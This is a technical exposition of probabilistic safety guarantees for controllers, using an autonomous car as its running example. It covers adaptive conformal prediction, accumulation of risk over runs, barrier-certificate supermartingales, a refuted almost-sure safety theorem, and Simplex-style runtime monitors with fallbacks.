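Standard conformal prediction assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, which is false when conditions drift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjust the size of the prediction set after every outcome. Let $\alpha$ be the target error rate and $\alpha_t$ the rate that the method currently uses to build its set. A smaller $\alpha_t$ gives a larger set. After each step,

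$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is now a step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss.

#### The bound on the average

If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the method returns the set of all possible values, which can't miss. If it rises above 1, the method returns the empty set, which always misses. So $\alpha_t$ can never leave the range from $-\gamma$ to $1+\gamma$. Let $m_T$ be the share of the first $T$ steps in which the set missed. Adding up the updates gives

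$$|m_T - \alpha| \le \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)}{\gamma}\right).$$

This holds for every sequence of outcomes, without any assumption about how fast conditions change. With the same settings and $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the bound depends strongly on the length of the run:

| Steps | Largest possible difference from 10% | Highest possible average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 181 points | No useful limit |
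| 1,000 | 18.1 points | 28.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.8 points | 11.8% |

The bound is therefore useless for the 100-step run of the car example. A larger step size tightens it but makes the sets fluctuate more. The average error rate alone is also a poor measure of the sets' quality. A method that returned the set of all possible values nine times and then the empty set once would have an error rate of exactly 10%.

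#### Failures in a cluster

The misses can also come in a row. Suppose the car drives for 800 steps on an easy road without a miss, so that $\alpha_t$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the sets become small. If the road then changes abruptly, the method can miss 112 times in a row before $\alpha_t$ falls below zero. The average error rate over the 912 steps is 12.3%, close to the target. But at 0.1 s per step, the misses last 11 seconds, several times as long as the car needs to stop, and during that time the filter uses sets that don't contain the true braking capacity.

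Gibbs and Candès point out that their result for long periods gives no information about a single step. They prove a separate result for single steps, which depends on how fast the ideal value of $\alpha_t$ changes. If this value changes by an average of 0.01 percentage points per step, the typical difference between the actual and target error rates can still be about 12 percentage points, even with the best step size and in the most favourable case their formula covers. The result also assumes that the conditions follow a stable random process, so the guarantee for single steps again requires assumptions about change. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) accordingly describes coverage on average over the data stream as a weaker guarantee.

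Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method by predicting the volatility of share prices and measuring the error rate over periods of 500 trading days. The method kept the error rate close to its target, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a method with a fixed $\alpha$ failed. But a 10% error rate over 500 days allows 50 misses, which could fall on every trading day for ten weeks. Such a run of misses matters more for a car than for forecasts judged by their long-term average.

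The update also needs the true outcome after every step, and gentle braking doesn't reveal it. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed outcomes as an open problem.

### Estimating a rate limit from data

A designer who wants safety at every step still needs a number for the maximum change. One way to get it is as follows:

1. Calculate how long the car needs to detect a change, respond and stop. In the example this is 3.8 s.
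2. Record the braking capacity on many trips with a test vehicle that can measure it.
3. For each trip, find the largest fall within any 3.8 s.
4. Take the largest of these values and add an allowance for measurement error. If each measurement can be wrong by 0.1 m/s², the difference between two can be wrong by 0.2 m/s².

The measurements must be frequent enough to capture sudden drops. If the capacity drops from 8 to 3 m/s² within 0.1 s, the true rate is 50 m/s² per second. A record with one value every 10 s would show only 0.5 m/s² per second, and the drop would not appear at all if the capacity recovered before the next measurement. Smoothing the data also hides sudden drops.

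With 999 recorded trips, the chance that the next trip contains a larger fall than any of them is at most 1 in 1,000. This follows from the argument behind conformal prediction, which assumes that the recorded trips and the next one are exchangeable. A new route, a new season or worn tyres can make that assumption false.

No amount of past data can prove a limit on future change, because the same past can be followed by different futures. Physical knowledge can support such a limit. For example, weather changes a road's temperature gradually. But the car also moves, so it can cross from one surface to another much faster than any single surface changes. If grip falls by at most 0.01 m/s² per metre of road, the car's grip can fall by up to 0.2 m/s² per second at 20 m/s, but only 0.1 m/s² per second at 10 m/s. The slower car also stops sooner, so the extra distance it needs to stop shrinks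 from 2.6 m to about 0.2 m.

At the edge of an ice patch, the change in grip per metre has no useful limit, so the designer has to prepare for the lower grip in advance. A car that keeps a gap of 27.6 m can stop within that gap by braking at 3 m/s² if it drives no faster than about 13 m/s (46 km/h).

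## Adding up small failure probabilities over a run

Many of the methods described so far keep a machine safe at each step with high probability, but the risk over a whole run can be much higher. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of failure, the machine gets through 1,000 steps safely with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, so about 63% of such runs contain a failure.

Real failures are rarely independent, since a slippery road makes many steps dangerous at once. The rule that added up the failure probabilities of separate assumptions, called the union bound, also works for steps and doesn't need independence. If $F_t$ is the event of a failure at step $t$, then

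$$P(\text{any failure in the run}) \le \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} P(F_t).$$

A run with three failures counts three times on the right and once on the left, so the right side can't be the smaller one. With a risk of 0.1% per step, the two calculations compare as follows:

| Steps | Risk of the run if steps are independent | Union bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 100% |
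| 10,000 | 99.995% | No information |

The risk of a run can reach 100%, as in the earlier example where each run contains exactly one violation at a random step. It can also be as low as 0.1%, if one run in 1,000 fails at every step and all the others are safe. When the per-step risks add up to a small total, assuming independence barely improves the bound. To keep the risk of a 1,000-step run below 1%, a designer needs a risk of about 0.001% per step, with or without that assumption.

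### Why an endless run can be certain to fail

Suppose every action carries a risk of at least $\varepsilon > 0$, whatever has happened before. The machine survives the first step with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$. If it survives, it gets through the next step with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, and so on. Therefore

$$P(\text{no failure in } T \text{ steps}) \le (1-\varepsilon)^T,$$

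which tends to zero as $T$ grows. An endless run fails with certainty, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The same argument works for blocks of steps: it is enough that the machine always has at least a fixed chance of failing within the next 20 steps, for instance.

Gaussian noise often has this effect, because a single disturbance can be arbitrarily large. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) gives an example in which even the best input leaves at least a 30% chance of failure at every step, so at most 2.8% of runs go ten steps without failure. The paper therefore bounds the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed number of steps.

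An endless run can have a low total risk if the risk per step shrinks fast enough. A designer could allow 0.5% at the first step and halve the allowance each time, for a total of 1%. By the thirtieth step, the allowance would be about one in 100 billion, which is realistic for a machine that parks or moves steadily away from the hazard, but not for a car that stays in traffic.

### Local risk limits that ignore the past

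A probabilistic shield often limits risk over a short look-ahead. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normally allows an action if the machine can then stay safe for $h$ steps with probability at least $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 1% and a state offers a safe action and a risky one. The risky action causes a crash 1% of the time and otherwise returns the machine to the same state. The shield allows the risky action because the machine could take it once and then switch to the safe one. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the shield never blocks a policy that always takes the risky action, and that policy crashes in 63% of 100-step runs.

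The shield can avoid this by tracking the risk already taken. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that amounts to a route with two optional shortcuts and an unavoidable final stretch, each with a 10% crash risk. With one shortcut the total risk is $1-0.9^2 = 19\%$, and with both it is $1-0.9^3 = 27.1\%$. If the limit is 20%, the car may take the second shortcut only if it skipped the first. A shield that uses only the current position can't apply this rule.

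Heck and colleagues prove that no shield, even one that records the whole run, can keep every policy within a limit on total risk and also leave every acceptable policy alone. In their example, a coin toss sends a car left or right, each road has a safe action and one that causes a crash, and the limit on total risk is 50%. A policy that crashes on only one road is within the limit, but a policy that crashes on both has a risk of 100%. When a policy chooses to crash on the left road, the shield has no information about what it would have done on the right. Allowing the crash may let a policy exceed the limit, while preventing it may interfere with a policy that meets the limit.

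One compromise is an optimistic shield, which assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible elsewhere. It therefore never blocks an acceptable policy but can let the total risk exceed the limit. The other is a pessimistic shield, which assumes the worst and always keeps the total risk within the limit. In the experiments, the pessimistic shield permitted the same actions as a classical shield, which allows no avoidable risk.

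Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, build the long-term probability of staying safe into the rule applied at each step. The designer calculates this probability in advance for each state. The rule then limits how the next action may change it, so the controller needs only a short look-ahead while it runs.

### Bounding the whole run with a score

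A score can bound the risk of a run without adding up the risks of its steps. The designer gives each state $s$ a score $V(s) \ge 0$ that is at least 1 in every unsafe state. Suppose the score never rises on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t] \le V(s_t).$$

Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale. The probability that the machine ever becomes unsafe is then at most its starting score $V(s_0)$. The proof is short:

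1. Follow the score until it first reaches 1, and freeze it from then on. The frozen score doesn't rise on average either.
2. Its average at step $T$ is therefore at most $V(s_0)$.
3. In every run that has become unsafe by then, the frozen score is at least 1. In all other runs it is at least 0.
4. The average is therefore at least the probability of having become unsafe, so this probability is at most $V(s_0)$.

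The bound does not depend on $T$, so it also holds for an endless run. This result is a form of Ville's inequality, which *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses to bound the risk of leaving a safe set.

Suppose a filter controls a machine's distance from a hazard. At each step the distance grows by 1 m with probability 60% and shrinks by 1 m with probability 40%, and the machine fails at 0 m. Let the score at $m$ metres be $V = (2/3)^m$. Its average after one step is

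$$0.6 \cdot \tfrac23 V + 0.4 \cdot \tfrac32 V = V,$$

so it satisfies the condition. A machine that starts at 10 m has a score of 0.017, and its risk over an endless run is at most 1.7%. A union bound that used the worst risk at any step, which is 40% at 1 m, would be useless after three steps. The risk does not accumulate here because the machine tends to move away from the hazard.

#### When the score may rise

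Most machines operate in a limited space. Suppose a wall keeps the machine within 20 m of the hazard, so at 20 m it can only stay put or move closer. At the wall, the average score now rises by about 0.00006 per step. From any position, the machine has at least a $0.4^{20}$ chance of failing within 20 steps, so an endless run is certain to fail, and no supermartingale can bound its failure probability below 1.

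A finite run can still have a useful bound. If the average score may rise by at most $c$ per step, step 2 of the proof gives $V(s_0) + cT$ instead of $V(s_0)$, and

$$P(\text{unsafe within } T \text{ steps}) \le V(s_0) + cT.$$

In *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018) use this relaxed condition because the strict one requires a stable system whose noise vanishes at its resting point. For the machine near the wall, the bound on the failure probability is 2.3% after 100 steps, just under 8% after 1,000 and 62% after 10,000.

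Allowing the same rise everywhere makes the bound looser than necessary, since this score rises only at the wall. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) lets the allowance depend on the state and reports tighter bounds than an earlier method with a constant $c$. In principle, a designer could calculate the exact risk by dynamic programming, working backwards from the end of the run. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) proves that scores of this kind always give an upper bound on this risk, usually with much less computation.

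The inequality has to hold wherever the machine can go. Designers often check it only on a limited region, and *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) points out that the standard proof then assumes the machine never leaves that region, which the paper calls a strong assumption. Gaussian noise, for example, can push a machine out of any bounded region.

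### A false guarantee of safety with probability one

In continuous time, a common rule for a deterministic barrier function lets the safety margin $h$ fall at a rate of at most $h$. The permitted rate tends to zero at the boundary, so the machine never crosses it.

Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, a paper that the journal *Automatica* published in 2021, extended this rule to machines with random noise. The new rule limits the average rate of change:

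$$\text{average rate of change of } h \ge -h.$$

Clark claimed to have proved that a machine that starts in the safe set and obeys this rule stays there forever with probability one. A simulation of several agents avoiding one another seemed to support the claim.

#### The counterexample

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted the theorem using Brownian motion, the standard model of a quantity that moves purely at random. Clark had proved the original theorem.

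Suppose the state $x$ follows a Brownian motion, the safe side is $x \ge 0$, and $h = x$. The average rate of change of $h$ is zero, which is at least $-h$ when $x \ge 0$. The rule therefore holds throughout the safe side, but the process can still cross zero.

The probability of a crossing is easy to calculate. Once the process has reached zero, it is equally likely to be above or below zero at any later time. The probability of having reached zero by time $t$ is therefore twice the probability of being below zero at time $t$. Starting at 1, this gives

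$$P(\text{reaches zero by time } t) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sqrt t}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The process leaves the safe side by time 1 with probability 32% and by time 100 with probability 92%. Over an endless run, it leaves with certainty.

#### The flaw in the proof

Clark split time into intervals at the moments when the margin $h$ crossed a small level $\theta$, so that within each interval $h$ stayed either below $\theta$ or above it. Clark then showed by induction over the intervals that $h$ never fell below a simpler process $U$, and bounded the risk for $U$.

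This induction covers the whole run only if the intervals between crossing times do. Once a Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often within any period that follows immediately, however short. All the crossing times in the proof therefore coincide, the intervals have length zero, and the induction does not cover any later time.

Clark's proofs for more complicated constraints, and for machines that estimate their state with this type of barrier function, also fail because they relied on the same theorem. The guarantee had also been used in five other works listed by So and colleagues.

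#### The repaired condition

Clark had also proposed reciprocal barrier functions, which grow to infinity at the boundary. The proof for these used the same induction, but So and colleagues found a different proof that works. From it they derived a corrected rule for $h$. If $\mu$ is the average rate of change of $h$ and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise in $h$, the rule is

$$\mu \ge \frac{\sigma^2}{h} - h^2 k(h),$$

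where $k$ is an increasing function with $k(0)=0$. The new term $\sigma^2/h$ makes the controller push harder as the machine gets closer to the boundary. With $\sigma = 1$, the required push is about 10 at $h = 0.1$ and 100 at $h = 0.01$.

When the noise persists at the boundary, this guarantee requires an unlimited push, but not every unlimited push is enough. If the noise is constant and the push grows only like $1/\sqrt h$, the machine still has some chance of reaching the boundary, as So and colleagues prove. A push of $\sigma^2/(2h)$ is enough, so the corrected rule is somewhat stricter than necessary.

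No real motor can supply an unlimited push. In *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021) had already derived a much weaker guarantee from a rule like Clark's. If $h$ is never above 1 and starts at 0.5, their formula gives a probability of at least $0.5\,e^{-T}$ of staying safe until time $T$. This bound is 18% for $T = 1$ and 0.002% for $T = 10$, compared with 100% in Clark's theorem.

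*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) pointed out the contradiction between these results a year before the refutation. It also proposed a rule for controllers with limited strength. The rule has to hold only in a zone near the boundary, where the score $e^{-bh}$ is a supermartingale. The value of $b$ increases with the strength of the push and decreases with the strength of the noise. In one example, $b$ is 200 and the zone is about 0.01 wide, and the paper concludes that a machine starting outside the zone stays safe forever with probability at least 86%.

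This conclusion does not follow either, because the supermartingale argument stops when the machine leaves the zone and so bounds only the risk of a single visit. In the paper's example, a controller that keeps pushing towards the boundary makes the machine hover about 0.1 away from it. Noise then carries the machine back into the zone repeatedly, with a new risk each time, so an endless run is certain to fail.

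### A theorem about forecast constraints

Tomashevskiy's theorem in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* uses a union bound to combine the errors of several learned components. The theorem is about a car's clearance, which is its distance to the nearest vehicle minus a safe distance that grows with speed. The method works as follows:

1. A network infers the context from the first moments of an episode, and another forecasts the contexts of coming episodes.
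2. Conformal prediction puts a set around each forecast. The theorem assumes that this set contains the true context with probability at least $1-\alpha$.
3. A third network makes a low estimate of the clearance at each of the next $n$ steps. The theorem assumes that the true clearance falls below each estimate with probability at most $q$.
4. The filter samples $M$ candidate plans and keeps those whose low estimates never fall below a margin $\epsilon$ for any context in the set.
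5. The car executes the first action of the plan with the best progress and smoothness. If no plan passes, it uses a fallback, such as braking in its lane.

For the clearance to fall below $\epsilon$ within $n$ steps, either the set must miss the true context or at least one of the $n$ estimates must be too high. By the union bound, the probability is at most

$$\alpha + nq.$$

Tomashevskiy extends this to a run of $T$ steps by dividing it into blocks of $n$ steps and adding up their risks:

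$$\left\lceil \frac{T}{n} \right\rceil (\alpha + nq).$$

With $\alpha = 5\%$, $q = 1\%$ and $n = 10$, the bound for one block is 15%. For 100 steps it is $10 \times 15\% = 150\%$, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%.

Because the context stays constant within an episode, the designer can count $\alpha$ only once if the filter also keeps the same set. The total, $\alpha + Tq$, is still 105%, because the clearance estimates alone contribute 100%.

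#### How much data a useful bound needs

A useful bound requires much smaller error rates. Conformal prediction needs at least $1/p - 1$ test cases to guarantee an error rate of $p$. If the designer splits the permitted risk equally between the context and the clearance estimates, the block formula requires at least:

| Limit on the risk over 100 steps | $\alpha$ | $q$ | Cases for the context set | Cases for the clearance estimates |
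|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 199 | 1,999 |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.005% | 1,999 | 19,999 |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.0005% | 19,999 | 199,999 |

Consecutive moments of one drive are not exchangeable, so each case should come from a separate drive. With these minimum numbers, the margin also has to cover the largest error in the data, which could make the filter very cautious.

Calibrating on whole runs takes far less data. The designer can record the largest clearance error in each of 99 runs and use the largest of these as the margin. If all the runs are exchangeable, this margin covers every step of the next run with probability 99%. But the new margin changes how the car drives, so the next run may not be exchangeable with the recorded ones. The designer can also test the finished filter. If it failed in at least 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 independent runs would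 be less than 5%.

#### Replanning, selection and the fallback

The theorem treats each plan as if the car carried it out for $n$ steps, but the algorithm executes only the first action and then replans. The car may therefore never follow any trajectory the filter checked past its first step.

Heck and colleagues use the coin toss example to show how such updates can go wrong. Suppose a shield starts by blocking both crashes, and relaxes its rules during a run whenever the relaxed shield would still keep the total risk within 50%. On the left road, it can permit the left crash because it still blocks the right one. On the right road, it can do the reverse. Each shield is safe on its own, but the policy crashes in every run.

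For the forecast filter, the designer can repair the argument by using only each new plan's estimate for the next step. If the context set stays fixed and a plan passes at every step, the bound is again $\alpha + Tq$. The longer look-ahead may still help the car avoid dead ends, but it is no longer part of the proof.

Choosing among many plans also raises the risk of error. Suppose 50 candidate plans are all unsafe, and each has an independent 1% chance of looking safe because of an estimation error. The chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39%, and if one does, the filter executes an unsafe plan. A 1% error rate for an average plan therefore doesn't imply 1% for the selected plan. The designer has to either calibrate the estimates on plans that the filter selected or add up the error probabilities of all the candidates. With 50 plans, adding them up raises the bound for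 a single block to $5\% + 50 \times 10 \times 1\% = 505\%$.

The theorem assumes that the car uses the fallback when no plan passes, but its conclusion applies only when a plan has passed, so the fallback is not proved safe. Braking in lane, for example, can be the wrong response when a lorry is close behind. If the car needs the fallback in 2% of blocks and nothing is known about its safety, the bound for 100 steps rises by another 20 percentage points.

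The algorithm and the theorem also use different context sets. The theorem uses the current episode's set for all $n$ steps. The algorithm checks step $k$ against the forecast for the $k$-th episode after the current one, even though the context does not change until the episode ends.

#### What the experiments measured

The main experiments again used a simulated motorway merge, with a context that could change between episodes. Tomashevskiy trained two standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, with three random seeds each, and varied the probability that the context stayed the same from one episode to the next. The table shows the collision rates without and with the filter:

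| Probability that the context stays the same | DQN without | DQN with | PPO without | PPO with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.55% | 0.21% | 5.44% | 0.21% |
| 95% | 9.34% | 0.12% | 5.72% | 0.28% |
| 85% | 9.90% | 0.74% | 10.95% | 0.31% |
| 70% | 18.83% | 0.20% | 16.21% | 0.21% |
| 50% | 19.12% | 0.95% | 16.56% | 0.20% |

On average, the filter reduced the collision rate from 11.76% to 0.34%. The reward rose in eight of the ten comparisons and fell by at most 6% in the other two, which suggests that the filter did not reduce collisions by making the car too cautious to merge.

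Tomashevskiy also tested the filter on other road layouts. The collision rate fell from 6.18% to 0.49% at an intersection and from 7.94% to 0.35% on a racetrack. The result for an ordinary motorway is less certain because two rows in the summary may have been mixed up. The summary lists 11.76% and 0.34% for the motorway, which are exactly the averages for the merging task, but it gives different figures for merging.

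A further experiment compared simpler versions of the method on the merging task, with a 70% chance that the context stayed the same:

| Version | Collision rate | Reward | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 17.52% | 10.47 | 19.36 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 | 27.52 |
| Constraint based on the current context | 2.74% | 10.91 | 16.33 |
| Forecasts without conformal calibration | 2.03% | 10.51 | 15.75 |
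| Full method | 0.21% | 11.73 | 13.78 |

Adapting the constraint to the current context more than halved the collision rate compared with the fixed constraint. Forecasting added little, which is plausible because the context is constant within an episode. Conformal calibration then cut collisions almost tenfold.

The full method also had the smallest minimum distance of all five versions. Tomashevskiy treats this as a trade-off between mobility and distance, since the aim is to prevent collisions. The theorem, however, limits how often the clearance falls below $\epsilon$, which can happen many times without a collision. The low collision rates are good evidence that the filter works in these simulations, but they don't test the theorem's bound. Tomashevskiy leaves detailed measurements of the calibration's coverage and the filter's intervention rate to future work.

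## Monitoring the assumptions and handing over to a fallback

None of the guarantees so far covers a run in which one of its assumptions fails. A designer can extend a guarantee to some of these runs with a runtime monitor, a component that checks an assumption while the machine operates and hands control to a fallback when the check fails. Let $D$ mean that the monitor detects the failure of assumption $A$ while the fallback can still succeed. The guarantee then changes from $A \Rightarrow S$ to

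$$(A \text{ or } D) \Rightarrow S.$$

This claim covers more runs, but it adds three assumptions:

1. The monitor can measure something that changes when $A$ fails.
2. The alarm comes early enough for the fallback to succeed.
3. The fallback works in the conditions that made $A$ fail.

A fallback that does well in ordinary tests may not work in the conditions that trigger it. If the alarm means the road is icy, a fallback that brakes has to work on ice. *Physical AI* warns that a fault in shared sensors, models or timing can make the check and the fallback fail together. *Reasoning about the Reliability* explains that once one of two redundant systems has failed, the other is more likely than usual to fail. Copies of the same component also share its design faults, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours backups that use different algorithms or sensors.

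Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the road is too slippery in 5% of runs and that other causes make at most 0.1% of runs unsafe. If the monitor detects 90% of the slippery roads in time and the fallback succeeds on 95% of those, the bound on the risk falls from 5.1% to about 0.8%. But if the 95% was measured on dry roads, and the fallback succeeds on only half of the detected slippery ones, the bound is about 2.9%.

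### The Simplex architecture and its switching rule

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), who credits a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. It has an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified backup, and a decision module that chooses between them at every step. Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts Simplex, which hands over control completely, with filters that modify the control signal gradually.

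The decision module relies on a set of recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as safe states from which the backup keeps the machine inside the set forever. A common rule shrinks the set by the greatest distance the machine can move in one time step, and switches to the backup as soon as the state is outside the smaller set.

At 20 m/s, with braking at 5 m/s², the car again needs a gap of at least 40 m to be in a recoverable state. The margin has to cover anything the learned controller might do in the next 0.1 s. If it can accelerate at 3 m/s², the car could travel 2.0 m and reach 20.3 m/s, and it would then need 41.2 m to stop. The decision module must therefore switch to the backup at a gap of about 43.2 m. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead predicts the next state from the action the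 controller actually proposed, which avoids some unnecessary switches. It also requires the backup to stay in control for a minimum time, so that the system is stable before the learned controller takes over again.

The backup's recoverable set limits where the learned controller can operate. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, let the controller leave this set if it first supplies a sequence of actions that leads safely back. The decision module checks and saves this sequence, as a predictive filter does with its plan. Once a proposal fails this check, the machine completes the saved sequence and then uses the backup for the rest of the run. Abate and colleagues prove that this keeps the machine safe forever if the model is deterministic and correct. The recoverable set can therefore be small, but the decision module has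 to simulate many steps ahead within each control step. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, enlarge the usable region by choosing among several backups and calculating their safe regions for the current context.

All of these rules depend on the software that applies them. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex is safe only if the backup and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating system crash can remove the protection. The recoverable set also depends on assumptions. If the brakes weaken, a state can pass the test even though the car can no longer stop. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) therefore add a second switching rule based on monitoring the uncertainty in the system.

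An appealing feature of the design is that engineers can replace the learned controller without repeating the safety proof. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show when this is justified. The check has to produce a whole set of permitted actions, independently of the current proposal, and the probability that the set contains any unsafe action must be at most $\alpha_t$ at step $t$. The risk of the run is then at most

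$$\sum_t \alpha_t + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the probability that the safety argument made at design time, including the one for the fallback, is wrong. With $\alpha_t = 0.001\%$, 1,000 steps and $\eta = 0.5\%$, the bound is 1.5%. It holds for every learned controller, including one that tries many candidate actions until one passes.

### What a detection delay costs

Suppose the filter plans for a dry road that allows 8 m/s², so it brakes 25 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s. The road then becomes wet and allows only 5 m/s². A road-surface sensor detects this one second later, and the fallback brakes at once. The car travels 20 m during the delay and needs another 40 m to stop, so the road must become wet while the gap is at least

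$$v\ell + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 20 \cdot 1 + \frac{20^2}{2 \cdot 5} = 60 \text{ m},$$

where $\ell$ is the delay. The outcome depends on when the change happens:

| Gap when the road becomes wet | Gap when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 50 m | Stops 10 m short |
| 60 m | 40 m | Stops just in time |
| 50 m | 30 m | Hits the obstacle at 10 m/s |
| 40 m | 25 m, before the alarm | Hits the obstacle at 12.2 m/s |

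A filter that always planned for 5 m/s² would brake at 40 m and avoid the collision in all four cases. With the monitor, the car would have to start braking at 60 m for the same protection, which is worse than always assuming a wet road without a monitor. The monitor is useful when failures usually show up long before the car needs to brake, for instance when rain starts several minutes earlier, because the car can then use the shorter distance on dry roads. Lower speed also helps, since at 10 m/s the car travels only 20 m during the delay and braking combined.

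*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) expresses the switching rule in terms of time. At each sample, the scheduler calculates how much longer the current controller's safety certificate will stay valid, and switches to the fallback if that time is no more than one sampling interval. The theorem assumes that the switch takes no time. If the brakes need 0.2 s to build up pressure, a car at 20 m/s needs another 4 m to stop.

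### Deriving a monitor from a proof

A monitor should check the conditions that the safety proof relies on, because one that checks for collisions raises its alarm too late. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, derive such monitors from a model of the controller and the physics, together with a proof that every run of the model stays in an invariant set. At each step, the monitor checks whether any run of the model could lead from the previous measurements to the latest ones. If so, the proof applies to that step and the machine is still in the invariant set. A theorem prover converts this check into an arithmetic formula in advance, so the monitor only has to evaluate the formula on the measured values.

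Suppose the model allows the brakes to deliver between 4.8 and 5.2 m/s² when the controller orders 5 m/s². The car's speed must then fall by between 0.48 and 0.52 m/s in 0.1 s. If the measured drop is only 0.3 m/s, it is outside the range the model allows, and the monitor raises an alarm.

#### Recovery after a violation

Mitsch and Platzer prove one theorem for faulty commands and another for unexpected physical behaviour. The monitor can check a command before it reaches the brakes or the motor. If the command doesn't fit the model, the fallback replaces it, and the first theorem guarantees that the machine stays in the invariant set.

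The monitor can detect unexpected physical behaviour only after it happens, in the next measurement. By the theorem for this case, the machine would have stayed in the invariant set if the fallback had taken over at the start of the step and the machine had then followed the model. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a fallback started after the alarm will succeed.

Suppose the car starts braking exactly 40 m from the obstacle, but the brakes deliver only 3 m/s² in the first 0.1 s. By the time the monitor detects the problem, the car is 38.0 m away at 19.7 m/s and needs 38.8 m to stop, even if the brakes immediately return to 5 m/s². If they stay at 3 m/s², it needs 64.7 m. The designer therefore has to add a margin for the detection delay and show that the fallback works with the weaker brakes.

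#### Sensor errors and slow drift

When a sensor can be wrong by up to $\Delta$, the monitor checks whether some pair of possible true values within $\Delta$ of the two measurements fits the model. The controller must ensure that every value within $\Delta$ of its measurement lies in the invariant set. Mitsch and Platzer prove that passing the check then still implies safety, as long as the sensor error never exceeds $\Delta$.

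Comparing only two measurements at a time can miss slow drift, because after $n$ steps the true value can be up to $2\Delta(n+1)$ away from what the model predicts. Suppose the model assumes another car's speed is constant, $\Delta$ is 0.1 m/s, and the sensor reports 20.0, 20.15 and 20.3 m/s. Neighbouring readings differ by 0.15 m/s, which is within the 0.2 m/s limit, so both comparisons pass. But the first two readings together imply a speed between 20.05 and 20.1 m/s, and the third implies at least 20.2 m/s. Mitsch and Platzer's second monitor tracks these bounds and would raise an alarm.

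In their simulations, the monitors classified every step correctly when the sensors were perfect. With noisy sensors, 6% of the steps that passed the water-tank monitor should have raised an alarm, compared with none of those that passed the train-control monitor.

### Keeping a recovery plan ready when perception fails

A proof-derived monitor needs a model of how the measurements relate to the machine's state. Nobody can write down such a model for camera images. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, therefore use a detector of unfamiliar images and plan ahead for the loss of the camera. Their design has four parts:

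1. The designer chooses the largest perception error that the controller must tolerate. The designer also finds a recovery set, in which a simple policy keeps the machine safe without the perception network. For a drone, this could be the set of states in which it has landed in a field.
2. At every step, the controller makes a normal plan and a fallback plan that reaches the recovery set using only reliable sensors. Both plans start with the same action, so taking it keeps the fallback available.
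3. The detector gives each image a score for how unfamiliar it is.
4. If the score is too high, the machine carries out the fallback plan from the previous step, because the current position estimate may be wrong.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe for the whole run if it has a valid plan at the start, the disturbances stay within known bounds, and the alarm comes no later than the first excessive perception error.

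#### How likely the detector is to miss a failure

The detector is only a heuristic, so Sinha and colleagues calibrate it with conformal prediction. They calibrate on whole runs and use only the detector's score at the first excessive error in each. If $n$ recorded runs contain such an error, the probability of missing the first one in a new run is at most

$$\delta + \frac{1}{n+1} + \text{TV},$$

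where $\delta$ is a risk that the designer chooses and TV measures how much the errors in operation differ from those in the recorded runs. With 49 recorded failures, $\delta = 3\%$ and no such difference, the bound is 5%.

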